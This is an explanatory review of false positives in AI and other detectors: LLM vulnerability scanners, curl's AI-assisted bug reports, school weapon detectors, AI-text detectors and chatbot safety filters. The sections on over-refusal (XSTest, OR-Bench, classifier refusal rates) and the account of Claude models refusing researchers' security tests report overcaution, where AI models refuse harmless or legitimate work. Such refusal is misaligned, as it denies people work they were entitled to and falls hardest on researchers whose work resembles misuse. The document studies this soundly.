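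The study's measurements also depend on the method used. It reports a sensitivity of 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for the instruction-trained Llama, and presents Mistral as better at separating right from wrong answers. But Mistral's figure drops to about 1.5 when the scores are grouped differently, and its AUROC is lower than Llama's (0.713 against 0.773), so the claim that Mistral needs only a new criterion is weak. The two distributions had unequal widths in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, so the simplest formulas for $d'$ and $c$ would not have fitted.

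The probability a model gives an answer reflects how natural the answer sounds as well as whether it is true. In most conditions, the models gave the correct answer, as worded in the answer key, a lower probability than their own wrong answer. They were much better at separating correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones. A human check also found that the scoring program had marked many correct answers wrong (a missed-match rate of 30.1%). Cacioli argues that these errors affect all temperatures equally, but that is uncertain because the answers change with temperature.

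#### Changing the stakes

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, varied the stated risk instead. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sorted sentences in three tasks: positive or negative, spoken or written, and complete or missing the word "the". The prompt either mentioned no risk or specified that one of the two answers carried a high risk. Each measurement used at least 10,000 sentences.

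A model that responds sensibly should demand more evidence before giving the risky answer. With S1 and S2 as the two answers, $c$ should fall when S1 is risky and rise when S2 is. These are the results for the missing-word task:

| Model | $c$ when S1 is risky | $c$ with no stated risk | $c$ when S2 is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
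| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5's criterion shifted strongly in the right direction on all three tasks. The other two models' criteria usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less, and DeepSeek's small shift in the wrong direction in the table was not statistically significant. GPT-5's sensitivity also changed by up to 41% in some conditions, so the prompt did not always affect only the criterion.

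Cacioli's smaller models responded less well to instructions. A prompt to be cautious made them refuse some questions and lowered their sensitivity, but barely moved the criterion. The tasks were too different to show whether model size explains the contrast.

In separate runs, Servajean and Servajean asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratings separated right from wrong answers between 65% and 90% as well as those of an ideal observer with the same sensitivity would have.

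Neither result shows that a model monitors itself as a person might. Servajean and Servajean don't claim this, and they say their study does not address hallucination. Their results show that the criterion moved in a sensible direction, but not that it reached the point that would minimise the harm from errors. About half the sentences in the missing-word task had a word removed, so the task can't show how a model would behave when only one case in 1,000 is a threat.

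#### Stating the base rate

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models use a base rate given in the prompt. Six open models, each tested before and after post-training, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Under Bayes' rule, if the share of AI texts falls from half to 1 in 1,000, the odds that any given text is AI-written should fall by a factor of 999. The models without post-training adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much. A language model that screens for rare threats might therefore raise too many or too few alarms, even if its instructions include the correct base rate.

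Engineers could leave the base rate out of the prompt and correct the model's probabilities afterward, but that works only if the model ranks the cases correctly. In Laubrock's pilot work with chat messages, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance. The model tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than AI messages, and changing the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking.

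## How often do language models report security flaws that do not exist?

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. A language model can read code and report whether it contains a flaw, and where. It can also read system logs, which record what happened on a computer, and report whether they show an attack. In a recent test on whole software projects, the share of AI tools' warnings that were false ranged from 9% to 100%.

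### Scanning whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. Five of the tools use a language model inside a fixed procedure for finding flaws. Two are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which open files, search code and run commands in an order determined by the model. The other four are conventional static analysers, which search code for risky patterns without running it or using a language model.

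The researchers sampled 6,442 warnings and classified 5,896 (92%) as false. The table gives the share of false warnings for some of the tools. RepoAudit and IRIS are two of the fixed procedures, and CodeQL and Semgrep are conventional tools.

| Tool | False warnings, C and C++ projects | False warnings, Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 9% (2 of 22) | 32% (7 of 22) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 74% (40 of 54) | 82% (63 of 77) |
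| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 95% | not tested |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | not tested | 79% |
| CodeQL | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 93% |

Claude Code gave three times as many warnings as Codex but found fewer real flaws, 28 against 35. At the study's average costs, each real flaw cost about $3.70 to find with Codex and $8.30 with Claude Code. On a separate set of 265 known flaws, Claude Code found more, 72% against 62% for Codex. Claude Code's extra warnings therefore helped when flaws were known to be present, but were mostly false alarms when flaws were rare.

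Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference between Codex and Claude Code to checking. Codex ran 32 searches or other commands per warning, and Claude Code ran 21. But Claude Code ran nearly twice as many commands in total, and the two agents use different models, so the comparison can't show that more checking would have fixed Claude Code's errors.

Codex also labelled the warnings, including its own, as true or false. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them. They checked up to five true and five false warnings per tool in each repository, which should cover most of the 44 warnings Codex gave. Self-grading is therefore unlikely to explain much of its lead.

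### What the tools got wrong

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours sorting 355 warnings by hand to find the causes of the false ones. Codex then applied their categories to all 5,896.

In 63% of cases, the tool misread what a piece of code does. One model came across a variable named "new", which in C++ is also the command that reserves memory. It treated the variable as a pointer to freshly reserved memory and warned that the pointer might be empty.

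In another 15%, the tool lacked context from other functions. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because one function could stop early without releasing the memory it had reserved. The function that calls it releases the memory in that case, so there was no leak. In a further 9%, the tool overlooked a safeguard, such as a check on the user's input. In some of the remaining errors, the tool combined events that can't happen together. For example, a model checking the text editor Vim assumed that one program would run both the Windows version of a function and the version for a different operating system.

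These percentages depend heavily on which tools gave the most warnings. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced almost a third of all false warnings, and 88% of those came from misreadings. The causes were more evenly spread for Claude Code, with 42% misreadings, 19% missing context and 18% overlooked safeguards. The labelling method also undercounts missing context, because the labellers checked for misreadings first and recorded only the first cause that applied.

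Conventional analysers make the same kinds of errors. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on one multimedia project, and 4,827 of them arose because the programmers don't check whether certain functions return empty results. The checks are unnecessary because those functions guarantee that their results are never empty.

### Judging one function at a time

Benchmarks of single functions can be used to measure a false positive rate because the number of harmless functions is known. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python. The published counts imply that 78 were vulnerable and 72 harmless. The researchers build SuperIntel Defense-LLM, a competing product that came first in their test.

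The last three columns below follow from the recall and the false positive rate. A higher sensitivity ($d'$) is better, and a negative criterion ($c$) means the model leans towards answering "vulnerable". The final column applies Bayes' rule to code in which 1% of functions are vulnerable.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
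| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 2.32 | 0.14 | 8.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 1.94 | 0.05 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 1.85 | −0.34 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 1.09 | −0.11 | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 1.70 | −0.49 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 1.60 | −0.63 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 1.37 | −0.58 | 1.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled 103 of the 150 functions (69%) as vulnerable. About 70% of Sonnet's flags were correct, but only because half the functions had a flaw. In a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, Sonnet would flag about 92 of the vulnerable functions and 4,267 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. Even for the vendor's own model, the share would be 8%.

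High false positive rates have different causes in different models. Sonnet strongly favours the answer "vulnerable", so a stricter threshold would remove many of its false alarms. GPT-5.4 favours that answer only slightly, but is worse at distinguishing vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Because there were only 72 harmless functions, each rate is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little.

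### Attack logs and severity ratings

Models also raise many false alarms when they read logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 on 51 scenarios. Some scenarios included a simulated attack, and others had only ordinary activity, such as installing software. The researchers split the logs into chunks that fit in a prompt.

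On logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency, all five models detected all five attacks when asked only whether an attack had occurred. GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless log chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

Different models rarely made the same error. Across all the tasks, 350 false positives each came from only one or two models, and 19 each came from four or more. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining models could therefore reduce false alarms, but the gain over the best single model appears small in their data. On the attack-or-not question, requiring votes from at least four of the five models to raise an alarm would detect all ten attacks with 14 false alarms. GPT-5 alone detected all ten with 15.

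Models from the same developer add less to such a vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115 of the same set, so their false positives must have overlapped on at least 86 chunks.

In 18 of the 19 widely shared errors, the models' explanations relied on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Renaming the task and asking again would be a better test of whether the name caused the error, since a model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its answer. Four of the 19 errors involved activity that security teams might reasonably disagree about, such as switching off integrity checks.

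Even when a flaw is real, models can exaggerate its urgency. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 384 real vulnerabilities. The models rated each flaw on factors such as whether attackers were already using it, and a fixed decision tree turned the ratings into one of four levels of urgency, from "Track" to "Act".

All four models rated flaws too high more often than too low, and three rated them too high more often than correctly. The exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave about 22,200 correct ratings and 11,900 that were too high. Random errors would produce part of this imbalance, because most of the flaws belonged in the lowest category, where a wrong rating can only be too high. All four models are now old.

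### Which explanations have been tested?

Researchers have proposed four causes for these excess warnings: prompts that presuppose a flaw, excessive caution, missing context, and training data with many examples of flaws. The effect of the prompt has the best experimental support.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with different wording around it. The C and C++ part of the test had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. One version of the prompt warned that missing a flaw could lead to a serious breach. Another pointed out that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms. The table gives the increase from the second version to the first, in percentage points:

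| Model | Increase in recall | Increase in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The alarming wording made the models flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, so it lowered their threshold without making them better at telling the two apart. Stating an earlier verdict in the prompt could have the same effect. When the prompt said that an automated check had marked the code vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 points higher and its false positive rate 32 points higher than when it said the check had marked the code safe. GPT-5.2's recall was 9 points lower and its false positive rate 11 points lower.

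Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Some correct verdicts are therefore lucky guesses, so recall figures that count only the verdict overstate how often models find the flaw. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which may have hindered the models' reasoning.

Better prompts can reduce false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study of badly structured code in which models accepted false premises in the prompt unless instructed to reason from the evidence first. Anand and colleagues rewrote their log-analysis prompts to describe attackers' behaviour more precisely and to exclude common harmless activity. False positives usually fell, often with no loss of detected attacks. With the new prompts, models also rated suspicion as low, medium or high, and only "high" counted as an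 alarm, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold.

The evidence that models are too cautious is indirect. Compared with a neutral prompt, the warning about a breach left average recall almost unchanged, while the sentence about false alarms cut recall by 25 points. We would expect this if the models already treated a missed flaw as the worse error. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that caution also leads models to exaggerate severity, but they didn't test this.

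Missing context causes some false warnings, as the Linux example shows, but experiments haven't established how many of them extra context would prevent. Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. Recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. This shows that missing context causes agents to miss real flaws, which is a different error from reporting false ones.

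Anand and colleagues varied the length of the log chunks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for an attacker moving between computers, its false positives fell from 17 to 2 as the chunks grew from 200 to 1,600 lines. But longer chunks also mean fewer prompts, and so fewer chances for a false positive. When the model had to decide whether a chunk contained an attack, the share of harmless chunks it flagged rose from 74% to 100%.

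The training data explanation has the weakest support. Dahiya and colleagues claim that models over-report flaws because security training data contains too many examples of them, but they didn't test this by varying the data. Their own model has a lower false positive rate, but they also trained it to answer "harmless" when uncertain, which could explain the difference. Testing the claim would require training otherwise identical models on code with different shares of flaws.

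### From invented reports to real ones

Despite these error rates, AI tools found many real flaws in 2026. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Open-source maintainers receive both real and false reports, and the best record of these reports comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

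In May 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". Invented reports were arriving so fast that Stenberg started banning anyone who sent one.

In *ignore the slop* (2026) and other posts, Stenberg recalls that the first accurate report among the invented ones came from a Google team in August 2025. In September a researcher using an AI code analyser sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. Junk reports kept arriving, and curl closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Stenberg gave a conference talk that day about both the useful reports and the junk.

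The invented reports then almost disappeared, a change that *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates to March. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all were written with AI. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) puts the rate at more than one report a day by late May. At one a day, a 15–16% confirmation rate would mean 55 to 58 vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's forecasts.

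At a confirmation rate of 15–16%, about five in six reports don't describe a new vulnerability. Many of these describe ordinary bugs, others repeat someone else's earlier report, and few describe flaws that do not exist.

The change probably has other causes besides better models. Ending the bounty removed the financial incentive to send junk reports, and people may discard a model's weaker findings before submitting. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. etn.se's *New problem* adds that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed up his account. They now struggle to find time to deal with so many good reports.

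There is little evidence on the newest models. On 6 May 2026, the curl project received a report of a scan by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

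Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but repeated refusals on security grounds stopped them. The false positive rates from these benchmarks therefore describe models from early 2026 or before, and may be out of date for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Checking a warning before a person reads it

Language models can also remove false alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms that a conventional analyser had raised at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. A developer needs 10 to 20 minutes to review an alarm, so reviewing the false ones would take 55 to 109 hours.

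The best methods, which combined a language model with further static analysis, removed 94–98% of the false alarms, leaving between 7 and 20. If they kept all 105 real bugs, precision would rise from 24% to between 84% and 94%. One of these methods works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspicious line, then uses the model to help judge whether those conditions can occur. Checking alarms is easier for a model than an open-ended search for bugs, because each alarm names one possible bug in one place.

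A stronger check is a reproducible test, a small program or input that anyone can run to make the reported fault appear. It works like a second detector. Suppose the test succeeds for a share $t$ of real flaws and a share $u$ of false ones. Then

$$\frac{\text{true reports after}}{\text{false reports after}} = \frac{\text{true reports before}}{\text{false reports before}} \cdot \frac{t}{u}$$

If 80% of the 92 true reports and 1% of the 4,267 false reports from the program with 10,000 functions pass testing, about 74 true and 43 false reports remain. Precision rises from 2% to 63%, but the share of vulnerable functions reported falls from 92% to 74%. If only 0.1% of the false reports pass, precision reaches about 95%.

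Dahiya and colleagues tried a related approach on five web applications with 118 known flaws. The system found 83 of them when Claude Code followed expert procedures and decided for itself what to report. It found 68 when an ordinary program compared the application's responses and made the final decision, although the two versions also used different tools. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the decisions in the first version, it reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones. The researchers say the program's decisions cannot produce false positives, but elsewhere in the paper they put its false positive rate below 20%.

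Stenberg notes that AI-assisted reports to curl now often include a good reproducible test, which used to be hard for reporters to write. These tests probably helped improve the reports, but curl's record isn't enough to separate their effect from that of better models.

A test can prove that a program behaves as the report describes, but not that the behaviour is a flaw. The three false positives in the Mythos scan concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so a test might well have reproduced them. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, and that human reporters have the same trouble.

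## What happens when detectors flag harmless people and requests?

A false positive about a person can do much more harm than a false report of a software flaw, which takes a developer perhaps twenty minutes to review. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system raised an alarm about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos bag, which he had put in his pocket by then, according to his account in The Baltimore Banner.

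### The alarm at Kenwood High School

The school system uses software from a company called Omnilert, which searches images from existing security cameras for visible guns. If an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert's own staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the school system. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilert?*, gives this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
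|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| By 7:06 pm | School safety officials and a police representative review the images, find no threat and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal, who has seen the alert but not the cancellation, contacts the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The software made the first error. According to a lawsuit by Allen and three friends, it gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand and the reflective surface of what he was holding had triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed the error to the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image.

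An Omnilert reviewer then forwarded the image, so the first human check also failed. The school system's staff, who made the second check, recognised the mistake within two minutes, but communication then failed. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The precinct then sent officers to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, without mentioning the computer's uncertainty or the cancellation.

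Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and asked staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. Investigators heard that principals had attended training before the system went live but couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

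The Baltimore Banner reported a week later that Omnilert and school officials said the technology had worked as intended. That reasonably describes events up to 7:06, since the design accepts some false alarms and relies on people to catch them, but it doesn't cover the next 17 minutes. The students' lawsuit, dated 17 November 2026 in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that officials had no protocols to protect students against false alerts.

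### How often are weapon alarms false?

The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives, citing the inspector general, whose findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures hold for the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls.

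Matthews points out that this does not mean the other alerts were wrong about what was on camera, because some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. But from these figures, the software's probabilities seem far too high for a school. If 90% is a typical score for a forwarded alert, a calibrated system would be right about nine times in ten, and replicas are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the scores of the other alerts are not public.

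Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial system works, in schools or elsewhere. The best figures come from police, hospitals and regulators, and most concern a different technology from Omnilert's, which can find only a gun that a camera can see. Evolv's scanners use electromagnetic fields to look for hidden weapons as people walk past.

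When New York police tested Evolv scanners in the subway in 2024, they counted 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners found no guns but found 12 knives, according to The Independent. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of 130 alarms were correct, a precision of about 9%. At a New York hospital, more than 85% of Evolv's alerts over seven months were false, according to Gizmodo. The base-rate calculation predicts such results for a rare threat. Neither set of figures shows how many weapons the scanners missed.

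In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate, according to a complaint by the US consumer regulator, the FTC. This could mean that half of the people scanned set off a false alarm or that half of the alarms were false. FTC commissioner Ferguson called it a false positive rate that strongly diminished the scanner's advantages over metal detectors, which fits the first meaning better. Evolv settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

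A camera system can also miss a gun because of where the cameras point. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student killed a classmate and then himself. The company says he did not show the gun in view of a camera running the software. Such systems do find some weapons. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) describes the arrest of another Nashville student in March 2026 after a detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack.

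Weapon detectors may be less accurate in schools than their makers claim. CurvePoint, which looks for hidden weapons by measuring how bodies and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals, told CBS News that its model was 95% accurate, with a false positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, a school that scanned 1,500 students each morning would have about 60 false alarms a day. If fewer than one student in 20 carried a weapon, a detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 95% accurate. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched the system off after it repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The superintendent said of its accuracy, "It's not near 95%" (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026). CurvePoint's chief executive replied that the school was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges".

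These errors mostly burden students, usually with delays and bag searches. Evolv says that its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in schools. If the subway's rate applied to them, about 36,000 would set off a false alarm every day. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through so that staff can see what set off the scanner. Staff there can usually resolve an alarm with a quick bag search, but police who respond to a report of a gun have no equally harmless way to check.

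### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and editors use another kind of detector to find text that a language model wrote, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged the same 18. The same detectors were nearly always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

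The proposed explanation is that the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives every word in an essay a probability of 1/10, the essay's perplexity is 10, and if the probability is 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Language models mostly choose probable words, so a detector can treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But someone writing in a second language may stick to common words and familiar phrases, which also lowers perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

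Liang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the essays' vocabulary. After ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer word choices, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to about 57%. The first result is a particular problem for the detectors, because AI editing made the essays less likely to be flagged. The experiments also help with a weakness in the main comparison, where the two groups differed in age and assigned task as well as first language.

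The bias is not inevitable. In 2024 Jiang, Hao and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE exam for postgraduate applicants, trained their own detectors on GRE essays. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native speakers. The training data included essays that native and non-native speakers had written for the same kind of task. Few teachers could arrange for a commercial detector to be trained this way.

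Commercial detectors have also improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, tested three of them and one free detector on nearly 2,000 passages written by people, including news, reviews and résumés, and on AI versions of those passages. The best, Pangram, had false positive and miss rates close to zero on most kinds of text. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still catch AI text reliably. The free detector did much worse. The 61.3% figure therefore describes the detectors of 2023 and should not be applied to all of today's products. However, a low average false positive rate on news and reviews does not establish how often a detector wrongly flags essays by learners of English.

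Even a low false positive rate can lead to many accusations at a large university. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a 1% false positive rate, and Vanderbilt reasoned that at that rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin the year before.

A flagged essay is harder for a person to check than a flagged image from a security camera. A safety officer can see that nobody in the picture is holding a gun, but an essay contains no equally plain evidence of who wrote it. Practice seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used ChatGPT for writing was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Few schools could have five such readers check every essay, but a school could have them check the few that a detector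 flags.

### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

A chatbot acts as a detector when it refuses a request that looks dangerous. If the request is harmless, the refusal is a false positive, which researchers call over-refusal. Over-refusal differs from the abstentions discussed earlier because the model may well be able to answer correctly.

XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts of ten types. One is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Another 200 prompts have similar wording but are harmful, such as a question about how to kill a person. These help identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Individual words such as "kill" seemed to trigger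 many refusals, much as a suspicious task name misled models reading computer logs.

OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, does this on a larger scale. Language models rewrote harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and other models checked that they were harmless. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests. The tested models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. In signal detection terms, the models differed more in their criterion than in their sensitivity.

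Neither test measures how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because the prompts are chosen to look dangerous. OR-Bench's hard set consists of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had already refused. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models refused less than 0.5% of more typical harmless requests.

Companies also run separate classifiers that block a conversation if it seems to involve serious misuse, such as making a biological weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version, or 1 in every 2,000 requests.

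These are shares of all traffic, so they include any requests the filter correctly blocked. They give an upper bound on how many users it wrongly stops, but not its precision. If only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, at least 490 of those 500 refusals are false positives.

A company can also make each mistake less harmful. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the filters would sometimes flag normal content and let users continue a blocked conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that it considered less risky. A wrongly flagged user then gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic also reported that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the filters, which roughly agrees with the fall from 0.38 points to 0.05%. Anthropic supplied all of these figures.

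### Appeals, unequal errors and missing figures

The three systems leave people with different chances to correct a mistake. A chatbot user can rephrase the question at once or try another model. A student accused of cheating can show drafts or a document's editing history, but only if the school accepts such evidence. Allen had no chance to object before the police arrived, and he sued 13 months later. No operator seems to publish how many people challenge a decision or how often they succeed.

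Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups. The 2023 essays show this most clearly, with a large gap in error rates between two groups of innocent writers. The question is still open for weapon detection. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part in both the alert and the principal's call. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software does not consider a person's race or gender.

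That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a perplexity detector doesn't consider a writer's first language either, yet it can flag learners of English far more often than native speakers. To test Omnilert for bias, investigators would need to know how many false alerts there were for each group of students and how often the cameras recorded each group. They would need to test the principal's decision to call the police separately, because people may treat alerts differently even when the detector is unbiased.

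False positives from misuse filters probably fall on people whose work resembles misuse, such as Dahiya and colleagues, whose tests of two Claude models ended in refusals. This may not be visible in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a filter refuses 500 requests in a million, and biologists send 1,000 of them but receive half of the refusals. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but the biologists' rate is 25%. Anthropic has offered customers in biology and security a way to apply for an exemption, which helps researchers with a company account more than a student working alone.

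Text detectors are the easiest of the three to check from outside, because anyone can run them on essays whose authors are known. Only the company that runs a misuse filter can measure how it handles real traffic. According to Blad, no US federal agency tracks even how many schools use weapon detectors. The most detailed figures for Baltimore County became public only because of complaints to the inspector general.

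## Why do people see threats and patterns that are not there, and do machines do so for the same reasons?

People raise false alarms too. A hiker may jump back from a stick that looks like a snake, and many people see faces in clouds or suspect a plot behind a coincidence. Evolutionary psychologists argue that people evolved to make such errors because they do much less harm than the opposite errors, such as missing a real snake. Perception researchers argue that the errors happen because the brain uses expectations to interpret unclear signals.

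### Cheap errors and expensive ones

Engineers make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. Haselton and Buss (2000) argued in *Error Management Theory* that natural selection has shaped human judgement in a similar way. If one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors more than the other, we should have inherited a tendency to make the less harmful one, even if that means making more errors overall.

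The physician Randolph Nesse calls the same idea the smoke detector principle. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Let $p_D$ be the probability that it is one, $C_R$ the cost of fleeing, and $C_D$ the cost of staying if the lion is there. If fleeing gives complete protection, it pays whenever

$$p_D > \frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, it is better to flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Suppose someone hears 100 noises, each with a 2% chance. Ignoring them all would lead to two attacks on average, equivalent to losing 20,000 calories. Fleeing every time would use 10,000, although on average 98 of the flights would be unnecessary. This is the scanner's cost rule again, where $C_R$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_D - C_R$ is the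 extra cost of a miss.

Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but that holds only if every noise is exactly at the threshold. If 60 noises have a 1% chance of being a lion, 30 have a 10% chance and 10 have a 50% chance, about nine of the 100 noises are lions and fleeing is a false alarm 91% of the time. Nesse applies the principle to coughing, fever and anxiety as well. Because so many of these responses are unnecessary, doctors can often suppress them safely, but suppressing a cough after surgery occasionally leads to pneumonia.

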